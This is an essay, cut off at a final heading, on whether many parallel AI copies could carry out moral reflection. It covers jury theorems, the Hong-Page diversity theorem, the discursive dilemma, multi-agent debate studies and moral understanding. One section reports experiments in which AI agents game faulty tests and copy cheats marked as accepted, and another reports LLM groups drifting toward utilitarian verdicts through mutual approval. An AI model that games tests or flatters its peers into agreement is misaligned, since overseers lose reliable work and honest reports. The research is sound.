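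*Does this democracy work?* (Williams 2025) sets out Joshua Cohen's 1986 framework for epistemic democracy. In this framework, a standard of correctness, usually justice, exists independently of the vote, voters sincerely report what they think meets it, and the procedure tends to find what does. Hélène Landemore argues that, under reasonable assumptions, rule by the many will probably do better than rule by any few. In *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), Goodin and Spiekermann reinterpret the assumptions of Condorcet's jury theorem so that it covers more real decisions.

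Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, makes a more modest claim. He points out that a coin toss would be as fair as an election and much cheaper, so people who prefer elections must expect voters to do better than chance. His model is the jury trial, whose verdicts are binding even when mistaken because trials tend to get things right. That tendency may be enough for ordinary laws, which voters can repeal, but it is much less reassuring for a step that nobody can undo, because that particular decision needs to be right.

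### What a moral vote could be right about

Estlund assumes only a minimal kind of moral truth. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that it is unjust, and anyone who thinks that some things are unjust already accepts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) adds that the theorems could apply even if people constructed the moral facts themselves, as long as they did so before the vote. Voters could then be right or wrong about what their community's norms imply, but their vote could never show that the norms were bad.

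Ord's fallback better suits someone who denies moral truth, because it looks for the answers people would converge on under ideal reflection. What people would conclude is a matter of fact, so a thousand AIs could each predict it and then vote. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), thinks AI would find such facts more easily because people can verify them. This seems too optimistic, since the obvious way to verify the prediction is to carry out the whole reflection. If the AIs' vote were itself the ideal reflection, the majority would be right by definition, and the jury theorem would add nothing.

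Jury theorems can also be read without assuming a shared moral truth. Each voter reports which option best fits their own values. If voters are usually right about this, a large majority will probably choose the option that fits most people's values. But a million copies of one model share at most one set of values, so each copy would have to vote on behalf of a particular person.

### A majority that size made worse

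In February 1959, Swiss men voted on whether to let women vote in national elections, and about two thirds said no. If excluding women was unjust, a man picked at random from those voters had about a one in three chance of being right, and the majority of a larger random panel would have been even less likely to be right.

| Men on the panel | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
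| 3 | 26% |
| 11 | 12% |
| 101 | 0.03% |

In 1971, about two thirds of the men who voted said yes. Twelve years of argument and social change had produced a majority that adding more voters of the same kind in 1959 could not have produced.

Estlund thinks voters can easily be "dumber than a coin flip". People answer moral questions from systematic views rather than by guessing at random, and if those views are sexist, they will lead people to wrong answers on many questions about women.

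An epistemic democrat could reply that the Swiss electorate left out women, who knew most about the injustice. Letting everyone vote brings in people with different biases, which may cancel out. This is a good reply for women's suffrage, but it doesn't help when the victims can't vote, as with farm animals. AIs could vote on the animals' behalf, but they would have learned about animals mostly from text written by people who eat meat, and may share those people's biases.

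Another reply is that a group can do well overall even if its voters tend to be wrong on some questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann that assumes only a *tendency to competence*. For example, questions on which voters are right 60 percent of the time must be at least as common as questions on which they are right 40 percent of the time. Majorities in larger groups are then more reliable, but they don't approach certainty. Suppose voters are right 60 percent of the time on seven questions in ten, 40 percent on two, and 50 percent on one. A single voter is right 55 percent of the time overall, and the majority in a very large group is right 75 percent of the time.

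This theorem is more believable, but nobody knows how many moral questions are of the misleading kind, though probably quite a few are. For instance, some democracies allow euthanasia and others ban it, so if the right law is the same everywhere, some of their legislatures are wrong.

The theorem's two main assumptions, that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, are also hard to satisfy together. Votes are independent only if we hold fixed whatever influences all the voters at once, such as the sexism of 1959. But then the voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If we average over many societies and questions instead, voters look more competent, but their errors are no longer independent. The shared errors of AI models create the same problem.

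Even competent voters who all want the right result may have a reason to vote against their beliefs. Suppose nine copies of a model serve as a jury, and each believes that the defendant is guilty. One copy reasons that its vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent jurors would believe in innocence, so innocence would be more likely than it had thought, and it votes to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they acquit someone they all believe is guilty. The reasoning fails when they all use it, because it assumes that the other jurors vote sincerely. Copies of one model may be unusually likely to all make this mistake, so it would be safer to ask them what they believe than to ask them to bring about the right verdict.

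### Options that nobody put on the ballot

In 1788, the British Parliament limited how many enslaved people a ship could carry, but it didn't abolish the slave trade until 1807. The limit was better than no limit, so the 1788 vote could count as correct under a jury theorem. Estlund points out more generally that even if voters choose well between the last two options, there may be no reason to think those were the best two available.

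The wording of the question also matters. Suppose there are ten theories of population, one of them correct, and each AI picks the correct one 28 percent of the time and each of the others 8 percent of the time. If a large group votes on all ten at once, and the errors are independent, the correct theory will almost certainly get the most votes. But if the group votes yes or no on each theory separately, about 72 percent will vote against the correct one, and the group will reject all ten.

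A very specific claim is hard to recognize as true, while its denial covers so many possibilities that it seems safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of incredible truths. Most moral theories are this specific, so voting on them one at a time is a bad idea.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Landemore relies on discussion as well as voting. She draws on a 2004 theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which they summarized as "diversity trumps ability". In their model, a solver improves the current answer until they get stuck, and then someone else tries. The group stops when nobody can improve the answer.

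*Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives an example with four possible answers. A is worth 0.25, B 0.5, C 0.75 and D 1. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Starting answer | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A | B |
| B | B | C | B |
| C | D | C | C |
| D | D | D | D |

Solver 1 has the best average, 0.75 against about 0.69 for each of the others. But from A, solver 1 gets stuck at B, and so would ten copies of solver 1. If solver 2 joins, the group can move from B to C, and solver 1 can then finish at D.

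*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* describes the model's improvements as happening one after another. A diverse group does better because it can keep taking steps after a uniform group would have to stop. This is a reason to mix different reasoners, but it doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks the "diversity trumps ability" theorem has almost no content. Her paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) shows that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs an extra assumption that no two answers are equally good. She illustrates the repaired theorem with six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick every solver at least once, and a group with all six always finds the best answer. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly pick the best solver more than fifty times,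 so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of that solver, who sometimes gets stuck. The theorem therefore compares a group that includes everyone with a single member of it. Thompson adds that it can't guide hiring, because employers can't clone applicants.

AI companies can clone their best model, though, so comparing fifty copies of it with a mixture of models is more realistic than the same comparison in hiring. Still, Thompson is right that the theorem doesn't show how much diversity is useful, or whether a mixture that leaves out some solvers would outperform the copies.

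Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched a circle of 2,000 points for the highest value, each using three step sizes between 1 and 20. Ten random solvers beat the ten best of the 6,840 possible ones. Thompson reproduced this result, but found that groups of solvers chosen to be as different as possible did worse than the typical random group. She credits the result to randomness rather than diversity. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* defends the diversity explanation. The best solvers tend to search in similar ways, while a varied group explores more directions and is less likely to get stuck all at once. These findings are compatible if groups benefit from having members who get stuck in different places, which Thompson's measure of difference didn't capture.

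Experiments with people have given mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes a study by Krause and colleagues in which diversity beat ability when people estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same people worked on an abstract statistical problem.

For moral questions, the most doubtful assumption is the first on Romaniega's list, that all solvers agree about which answers are better. He also points out that no solver in the model ever makes an answer worse. A totalist and a critical-level theorist disagree about what counts as an improvement, so each might undo the other's changes. The model fits people who share a moral theory and are looking for the policy it recommends, but not people who are choosing between theories.

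### When premises and conclusion get different verdicts

Most moral arguments have several premises, and a group can vote on either the premises or the conclusion. Suppose three judges agree that shrimp farming is wrong if and only if shrimp can suffer and causing that suffering for food is wrong. They vote as follows.

| | Can shrimp suffer? | Is it wrong to cause such suffering for food? | Is shrimp farming wrong? |
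|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority is inconsistent even though each judge is consistent. The judges condemn shrimp farming if they vote on the premises, but permit it if they vote on the conclusion. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. Estlund gives the example of a committee that finds a colleague excellent at both teaching and research, the two requirements for tenure, but still votes against tenure.

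Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that a cleverer way of counting won't solve the problem. They showed that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any consistent judgments the judges may have.
- It counts all judges equally.
- It decides every claim by the same test, using only the votes on that claim.
- It accepts either each claim or its denial, and the claims it accepts are consistent.

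The table is enough to prove this for three judges. Under the second and third conditions, only the number of yes votes can matter. If two votes are enough to accept a claim, the group accepts both premises but also accepts that shrimp farming is not wrong, since two judges think so, and this is a contradiction. If two votes are not enough, the group rejects the claim that shrimp can suffer and so must accept its denial, which has one vote. One vote must therefore be enough. But the claim that shrimp farming is wrong also has one vote, so the group accepts it while denying that shrimp can suffer, which is another contradiction.

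Groups can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. Voting only on the premises gives up the third, because the group then settles the conclusion by logic instead of by votes. This can be far more accurate than voting on the conclusion directly. Suppose both premises are true, and each of 101 judges has an independent 70 percent chance of being right about each one. Majority votes on the premises will almost certainly get both right. But a judge accepts the conclusion only after getting both premises right, which happens 49 percent of the time, so a majority accepts the conclusion only about 42 percent of the time.

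Longer arguments widen the gap. If judges are right about each premise 90 percent of the time, only about 48 percent of them will accept all seven premises of a sound argument. A large enough group would then probably reject the conclusion, even though nearly everyone accepts each premise.

People are sometimes better at judging conclusions than the reasons for them. Many people are surer that slavery is wrong than of any theory that explains why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the better method depends on which of the two the judges are more competent to assess. It also notes that reasons can matter in their own right, since a court has to justify its verdict as well as get it right.

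Dividing a moral argument among panels amounts to voting on its premises, even if nobody chose that method. If one panel had studied whether shrimp can suffer and another had studied the ethics of causing suffering, their combined answers would have implied that shrimp farming is wrong. Two of the three judges would have disagreed with that conclusion, but nobody would have found out. A simple safeguard is to ask some judges about the whole argument too, and to re-examine it if their verdict conflicts with the panels' combined answer, though this adds another step to the chain.

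Estlund isn't troubled by the dilemma because he thinks democracy needs good decisions, not group judgments. He imagines a patient whose doctors vote for treatment x, vote that anyone who gets x should also get y, and vote against y. If majority voting is the best way to decide about y, he says, the patient shouldn't mind the inconsistency. But this patient will get x without y, a combination that most of the doctors advised against. A long reflection is even more vulnerable to this problem because its conclusions, taken together, are supposed to guide many later decisions.

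### Measuring competence without an answer key

Whether to trust a panel on moral questions depends on whether its members are right more often than chance. Williams compares the difficulty of finding this out to a problem early chemists faced. They needed an accurate thermometer to know how hot some water was, but they needed to know how hot the water was to check the thermometer. Similarly, we need a reliable procedure to find out which moral decisions are correct, but we need to know which decisions are correct to check the procedure.

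Estlund responds by looking for a few cases where the answer is clear. He lists "primary bads" that everyone should want to avoid, such as famine, genocide and economic collapse. If democracies are good at avoiding these, he takes that as some evidence that they do well on other matters. Williams objects that people disagree about what belongs on the list, and about whether a particular war counts. He also points out that a thermometer with impure mercury can be right at the boiling point and wrong everywhere else. Similarly, voters may take great care to avoid a famine but little care over anything else.

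Robert Goodin and Estlund suggested in 2004 that the size of a majority indicates how competent the voters are. If 67 percent of independent voters choose the same answer, the average voter is right either about 67 percent of the time or about 33 percent of the time. Goodin and Estlund assume that voters are competent unless there is evidence against it. Under that assumption, the two-thirds vote by Swiss men against women's suffrage in 1959 would have been evidence that the majority was right.

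Williams prefers the chemists' actual solution, which the philosopher Hasok Chang calls epistemic iteration. They began with how hot things felt and used this to build crude instruments. With better instruments, they found that water doesn't always boil at the same temperature, so they switched to the temperature of steam as their reference point. In the same way, people could use their best moral judgments to assess a procedure, then use the procedure to correct some of those judgments, and repeat. This is reflective equilibrium applied to the judges as well as to their beliefs, and its steps happen in sequence. The process can also settle on a shared error, because if the experts who assess a panel have the same prejudices as its members, their assessments will be consistent with the panel's judgments even where both are wrong.

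Moral questions that people have now settled could serve as tests, somewhat like the chemists' fixed points. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before 1900, let it reflect, and see whether it came to support votes for women. Success would be encouraging, though the model could just be siding with the suffragists it had read. The test would also assume that today's consensus is correct.

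### Two schemes for testing AI philosophers

Bentham's Bulldog gives 60 percent odds that the world could, in principle, build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One argument for this is that evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they seem to have learned some philosophy, so AIs built to think well should be able to learn more. But someone who doubts that people have such knowledge will not accept the premise, and people rarely agree on which philosophical views are correct.

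*Can AI do philosophy?* describes two schemes for using AI to answer moral questions, the first from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to reasoning. One might give more weight to intuitions, for example, and another to simple theories. Developers would then test the AIs on checkable questions in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and put moral questions to those that did best.

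This test could be very useful for removing bad habits. An AI that is overconfident in its forecasts, or that ignores evidence against its favorite theory, will probably reason badly about ethics too. All the candidates can take the test at once, so it makes good use of parallel breadth.

Answers to checkable questions may not distinguish between the moral views that matter. Suppose two AIs reason identically, except that one finds it intuitive that adding barely happy lives makes the world better and the other doesn't. They will get the same scores in mathematics and forecasting no matter how many questions they answer, but give opposite advice about filling the galaxies. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions. They hope that superintelligent AIs would at least avoid common human biases, such as failing to grasp the scale of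 a problem. Avoiding these would prevent some errors, but it isn't obvious which intuitions about population are biases.

In the second scheme, an "escalating ladder", human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and developers would use the grades to improve the AIs. Those AIs would grade the next generation, and so on. The scheme relies on people's ability, which they often have, to recognize better philosophy than they can produce. Graders would assess skill rather than agreement, so a utilitarian should be able to give a Kantian top marks.

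The ladder tests moral reasoning directly, which Shulman's scheme doesn't. But it is serial, since each generation has to wait for the one before, and uncorrected errors can build up. If each handover had a 95 percent chance of preserving sound standards, the chance of their surviving 14 handovers would be below half. Graders may also reward arguments that merely impress them. And if skill at moral reasoning doesn't lead to moral truth, the ladder could produce a brilliant Kantian and an equally brilliant utilitarian, with no way to choose between them. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this possibility, but expects that enough skill would reveal which moral theories are true, much as enough knowledge of biology reveals that evolution is true.

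They suggest running several ladders with different models and trusting the answers on which the models converge, perhaps along with those from Shulman's scheme. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the models would be to agree if they were wrong. Suppose they would agree 95 percent of the time on a correct answer, but also 80 percent of the time on an incorrect one, because they all learned from the same books. Their agreement would then raise the probability that an answer is correct from 50 percent to only 54 percent. If they agreed on incorrect answers just 20 percent of the time, it would rise to 83 percent. Starting the ladders with philosophers who hold opposing views might make agreement on incorrect answers less likely, and developers could do this without knowing which philosopher is right.

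## What discussion among parallel reasoners changes

When parallel reasoners discuss a question, each round of exchange adds to the serial depth. If a thousand copies think for a day between exchanges, ten rounds take ten days, and adding another thousand copies doesn't change that. The copies can only vote if they never exchange ideas, and they are close to a single chain of thought if they do so after every step.

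### The cost of one missing round

Computer scientists use a problem called pointer chasing to study rounds of communication. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a million numbered cards. Each of Alice's cards gives the number of one of Bob's, and each of Bob's gives the number of one of Alice's. They start at Alice's first card, follow ten links, and must say whether the last number is odd or even.

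This is easy with ten messages. Alice reads out the number on her first card, Bob looks up that card and reads its number, and so on. Each number takes about 20 bits (binary digits), so they exchange about 200 bits in total.

With nine messages, they need far more bits. *Communication complexity of pointer chasing via the fixed-set lemma* (2025) gives a short proof that, if they must always be right and don't use chance, they must exchange at least n/8 bits, where n is the number of cards in each archive. Here that is 125,000 bits, more than 600 times as many. Bob can, for example, tell Alice early on whether the number on each of his million cards is odd or even. She can then announce the answer as soon as she knows which of his cards comes last.

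Randomness helps Alice and Bob a little. *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) proves that following k links with k − 1 messages takes on the order of n/k + k bits, even if they may be wrong a third of the time. The penalty for using fewer rounds also fades on very long chains. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) shows that once k passes roughly the square root of n (1,000 links for a million cards), following the chain takes nearly the same amount of communication however many rounds they are allowed.

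A missing round therefore does the most harm when each side knows a great deal and the chain is fairly short, as is often the case in philosophical discussion. A specialist on animal minds knows thousands of things that could matter to a specialist on population ethics, but finds out which one does only when asked.

AI copies could get around some of this because they can send so much at once. Bob's whole archive is only about 2.5 megabytes, and if he sent all of it, Alice could finish alone. But she would still have to look up ten cards in order. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) makes a similar point about AI agents, giving limits on depth that are the same whether agents send one token at a time or long messages. Sending everything also requires writing it down, and a philosopher's intuitions, unlike the cards, are hard to write down.

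### Debate compared with a vote

Pointer chasing is about reasoners who hold different information. Copies of one model that all read the same question hold the same information, so it is less clear what they gain by talking.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested this with teams of five copies of a small open model. In *multi-agent debate*, each copy answers a question, then reads the other answers and revises its own for a set number of rounds, after which the team votes. The seven question sets covered subjects including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. These are the average scores when every copy could read every other copy's answers.

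| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote with no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Debate did slightly better than voting on a few question sets, including medicine for Qwen. On arithmetic, though, Qwen teams scored 99 percent when they voted immediately and only 67 percent after five rounds of debate. One set asked which of two AI replies people had preferred, which is probably the closest thing in the study to a value judgment. Qwen scored close to 50 percent on that set whether it answered alone, voted or debated.

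Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model that works like an urn of coloured balls. Each copy has an urn with one colour for each possible answer, and it answers by drawing a ball. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has read, in that answer's colour. Suppose a of the S balls have the right colour and the copy reads N answers from copies with the same urn. On average, Na/S of those answers are right, so the expected share of right balls becomes

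(a + Na/S) / (S + N) = a/S,

which is the share it started with. Some debates move towards the right answer and others away from it, but on average they go nowhere. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies did stay roughly flat from round to round.

This also suggests why a vote after a debate can be less accurate than a vote before it. If five independent copies are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 68 percent of the time. If they then talk until they all agree, and their average accuracy is still 60 percent, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time, because all five are now right or wrong together.

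The theorem rests on strong assumptions. A copy's peers must on average believe in the right answer as much as the copy does, and the copy must give every answer equal weight. Most importantly, the model only counts answers. A good argument for the right answer carries the same weight as a bad argument for the wrong one, so the model leaves out the main reason for having a discussion.

### Why people can do better

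People solving logic puzzles seem to violate that last assumption. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E, or E and 4. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

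David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a puzzle of this kind to students in 1998. About 9 percent of those working alone solved it, compared with about 75 percent of groups of five or six. A vote among people who are right 9 percent of the time would almost never produce the right answer, so the improvement came from discussion. Once somebody asks, "but what if there's a vowel behind the 7?", the others can check the point, and it is hard to go back to the wrong answer.

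Choi and colleagues built an artificial version of this by fixing the answer of any copy that got it right. With five rounds of debate, Qwen's average rose from about 71 to 83 percent. This method needs an answer key, so it only shows how much there is to gain if copies keep their right answers. When the copies leaned towards the majority's answer instead, they did better than in ordinary debate, but their average was still slightly below that of a plain vote.

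In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for more realistic ways to favour the truth. They first made the starting answers more varied by drawing ten and keeping five that included as many different answers as possible. With this change, the chance that at least one of the five was right rose from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama.

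They also had each copy state its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. In the urn model, a copy now adds more balls when it is more confident. Suppose 60 percent of answers are right, and average confidence is 8 for right answers and 6 for wrong ones. Then two thirds of the new balls have the right colour, and the average belief in the right answer goes up. If the confidences were swapped, only about 53 percent of the new balls would have the right colour, and debate would make the copies worse.

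Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report confidence that matched their accuracy and to take account of each other's confidence. Debate that combined this training with variety beat voting in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 percentage points. Debate with variety alone beat voting in only 11.

Variety is easy to bring to moral questions, because copies can consider ten different answers without anyone knowing which is right. Well-calibrated confidence is harder, because the training rewarded copies for being confident when their answers matched an answer key, and moral questions don't have one. Good calibration might still carry over, since the trained models also did well on two sets of questions from outside their training, but those sets had answer keys too. A model could be well calibrated about science and still be far too confident about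 population ethics.

### When people agree about morality

Groups do sometimes agree on moral questions. Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2019) had more than 3,000 people at live events judge controversial actions, then discuss them in groups of three and try to agree on a common rating. The groups that succeeded often had a confident member with a moderate view and less confident members with extreme views. Confidence again determined whose opinion counted, but here it pulled the group towards the middle, and the experiment could not show whether the middle was right. The members may simply have found a rating they could all accept, unlike people solving Wason's puzzle, who come to agree because they can see the answer.

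### Groups that become more utilitarian

Discussion can also move a whole group in one direction. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ and two versions of Qwen) judge moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies. The groups talked for six rounds and were told to seek a consensus. Each copy rated how acceptable the action was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

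In "personal" dilemmas, somebody directly harms one person to save others, for example by pushing him off a bridge. Copies in groups found these actions more acceptable than lone copies did, with about 1.8 times the odds of giving a rating above any given level. For example, if a lone copy would rate an action 4 or higher 30 percent of the time, a copy in a group would do so about 44 percent of the time. The shift was largest for Gemma and smallest for GPT-4.1, where it was clear only in groups of three. Ratings did not shift significantly in "impersonal" dilemmas, where somebody causes the harm indirectly by flipping a switch.

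Human groups shift in the same direction. According to one study that Keshmirian and colleagues describe, this happens because people in groups give more weight to consequences but care about moral rules as much as before. The models varied. GPT-4.1 groups became readier to break a rule when the benefit was large. Llama groups also became more favourable to some decisions with the worst overall outcomes, which utilitarianism would reject.

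The shift is much better established than any explanation of it, and the paper's account of the causes is not entirely consistent. According to the text, groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them, but in the figures for individual models, impartiality fell in three and rose significantly in none. In those figures, five of the six models also became more willing to accept direct harm.

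One discussion that Keshmirian and colleagues print in full makes it hard to accept that the groups reasoned better, though a utilitarian could say they did, since they moved towards utilitarian views. In the scenario, an enemy doctor will kill both of a parent's children unless the parent hands one over. The two copies open with ratings of 2 and 3 for handing one over. By the fourth message the rating is 5, and one copy has introduced the idea of "moral resilience". After that they offer few new arguments and mostly praise each other and repeat themselves, yet both end on 6, and one gives 7 when asked privately afterwards.

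The tone of the discussions also suggests this. An automatic classifier labelled 12 percent of the arguments by lone copies as expressing approval, compared with 33 percent of those in groups. Models tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, and a tendency to approve could look like utilitarianism in dilemmas where the question is whether a harmful act is acceptable.

Something similar may happen to people. In an earlier experiment, published in 2022 by Keshmirian and two colleagues, people judged dilemmas privately, then as a group, then privately again. The group judgments were more utilitarian than the private judgments made before and after. If the discussion had given people better reasons, we would expect them to keep the new view once they were alone.

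The comparison with lone copies is also uneven. A lone copy wrote one answer, while copies in groups had six rounds, so some of the shift could come from thinking longer. Researchers could check this by having a lone copy redraft its answer six times. They could also start groups from high ratings and see whether discussion ever lowers them. If groups drift upwards wherever they start and whatever arguments come up, the drift is a feature of the groups rather than evidence about ethics. Until somebody has run such tests, it would be unwise to let groups of copies decide when it is acceptable to sacrifice some people for others. Averaging over many groups wouldn't help, because they all drift in the same direction.

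### Ten thinkers who never meet

Since discussion can mislead, one option is to keep the reasoners apart and hope that careful reflection leads them to the same conclusions. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates this with ten agents who each look for a reflective equilibrium on their own.

Each case is a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a harm is intended. A rule consists of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. The agents go through the cases one at a time, accepting those that fit their rule and rejecting the rest. Some cases come with an intuition. If the intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can change the typical case or the limit, ignore the intuition, or put the case off.

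Every agent is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, in which its rule fits all its verdicts. But when the ten agents started from different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria. They diverged less when they all started from the same rule, but they still drifted apart, and more so when more cases came with intuitions. Each conflict can be resolved in more than one way, and an early choice limits the later ones.

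The agents came close to a single equilibrium only when they shared the starting rule, the order of the cases, the habits for resolving conflicts, the number of intuitions and a ranking of which features matter most. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this implausible for people. It is more plausible for copies of one model, which could share all of these. But copies also generate text with some randomness, and in the simulation a little randomness in how agents resolved conflicts was enough to lead them to different equilibria.

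The model probably exaggerates the problem, because its agents can never revise a verdict. A philosopher who noticed that an early verdict was causing trouble would reconsider it. Still, if a thousand copies reflected separately for a simulated century and reached several hundred coherent moral outlooks, we couldn't choose among them on coherence alone.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who talked to each other would agree faster and more reliably. They mention legal precedent as one way this happens, since a judge who follows earlier rulings faces fewer forks. The drawback is that whoever decides first has a lot of power over the result, as with the two workers who took turns revising their views on free will and punishment.

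### How bad habits spread

Reasoners that exchange messages can spread bad ideas as well as good ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, measured how quickly bad ideas spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned that answer, but the instructions forbade tricks, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it.

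Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained only honest work, 4 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent when it contained a cheat marked as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the record, 34 percent of the agents who then saw one still cheated.

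A chat message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference, so agents seem to have copied what they saw without needing to be persuaded. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission, and that they learn a method from the code that they might not have found themselves. Both explanations are probably right, since the label increased copying but many agents copied without it.

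Vaid also placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of whom could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three further rounds, as each round gave cheating another chance to spread. The share was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest.

During moral reflection, one copy of an AI might find a slick way to dismiss an awkward objection, and a shared record might list the matter as settled. Other copies could then use the same argument to dismiss objections that deserve more serious consideration.

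The experiments suggest that a group should hear objections before it marks anything as settled. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20 percent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the record already listed it as accepted. Handing the next problem to a new agent also helps. Among agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those who hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 percent. Mixing models might also slow the spread of cheating, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied an accepted cheat.

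All of these tasks involved programming, and the agents had an explicit rule against cheating, so an honest agent could point to the rule and the faulty test. But when the bad habit is a way of arguing about ethics, the other copies may fail to recognise it as bad and therefore send no warning.

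## Understanding that builds up in one mind

Reasoners who read one another's conclusions can accept them without understanding why they are true. On many subjects this does little harm. For example, anyone can use the boiling point of nitrogen without knowing chemistry. Many philosophers think moral conclusions are different. If they are right, a reflection could reach the correct answers and still lack the understanding people wanted from it.

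### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) notes that it seems fine to ask a friend whether animals can suffer and to believe what she says. It seems odder to rely only on her word that eating them is wrong, even if she is right. On Hills's account, your friend's answer can give you the knowledge that eating meat is wrong, but not *moral understanding*, which is a grasp of the reasons why.

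This grasp consists of six abilities. Take the claim that a shrimp farm acts wrongly because it makes its shrimp suffer. Someone who understands why the farm acts wrongly can:

- follow another person's explanation of why it does;
- explain it in their own words;
- conclude that the farm acts wrongly on learning only that its shrimp suffer;
- reach the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a crab farm;
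- give the right reason on learning only that the farm acts wrongly;
- give the right reason in the similar case.

Someone who has only memorised the verdict would not know what to say if the farm began stunning its shrimp first. The philosopher Karen Jones describes a man in this position, Peter, who opposes sexism and recognises blatant examples but is bad at spotting subtle new ones, though he can sometimes see them once somebody explains. Jones thinks he should believe the women who point them out. Hills accepts that people with poor judgment may do better to defer, so she regards deference as less than ideal but not always wrong.

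She gives two reasons for wanting understanding. It lets people judge new cases correctly, and it lets them do the right thing for the right reasons, instead of because someone told them to. Judging new cases seems especially important for a long reflection, whose conclusions would have to guide decisions in situations nobody had foreseen. If reliable AI advisers were always available, people could ask them about each new case, but they would still be acting on someone else's word. Not everyone thinks that is a problem. Paulina Sliwa argues that deference looks odd in many of the usual examples only because the people in them don't know basic moral truths, such as that killing the innocent is wrong.

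Hills compares understanding to a practical skill, which people usually acquire by practice and not by being told. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative and the listener doesn't simply defer. On both views, the learner has to do some of the thinking, however many teachers they have.

### Understanding a whole subject

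Understanding animal ethics takes much more than understanding why one farm acts wrongly. The philosopher Catherine Elgin has written mostly about understanding a whole subject in this way. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, find four requirements in her account. A person must be committed to a broad, connected body of information, have good reasons for it, and be able to use it to draw conclusions and make arguments. The information must also be close enough to the facts, though it can include simplifications that are strictly false.

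People can reason well with a theory they don't believe. A historian, for example, may be able to explain fire using the old theory of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. A language model that argues skilfully for Kantian ethics and then for utilitarianism may likewise be able to use both theories without being committed to either.

These accounts suggest an argument against spreading a reflection over many minds. Understanding consists largely of connections between ideas. People can use a connection only if they have both ideas, and they usually have to grasp the ideas before they can grasp the connection. Understanding therefore has to come together in one mind and be built up in order. So even if a divided group could have justified beliefs, which the argument from holism rules out, nobody in the group would be able to do much with them.

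Baumberger and Brun give some support to the claim about order. People often can't say in advance how much precision they would give up for a simpler theory. They find out by making one adjustment after another, and working through such a series is often the only way to tell whether a view is in reflective equilibrium. But a person doesn't need to have reached the view that way, as long as someone can reconstruct a series of adjustments that leads to it. A reasoner could therefore take over a finished view and work through such a series without the dead ends. This would still take several steps in order, but probably far fewer than discovering the view did.

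### A theorem that nobody has read in full

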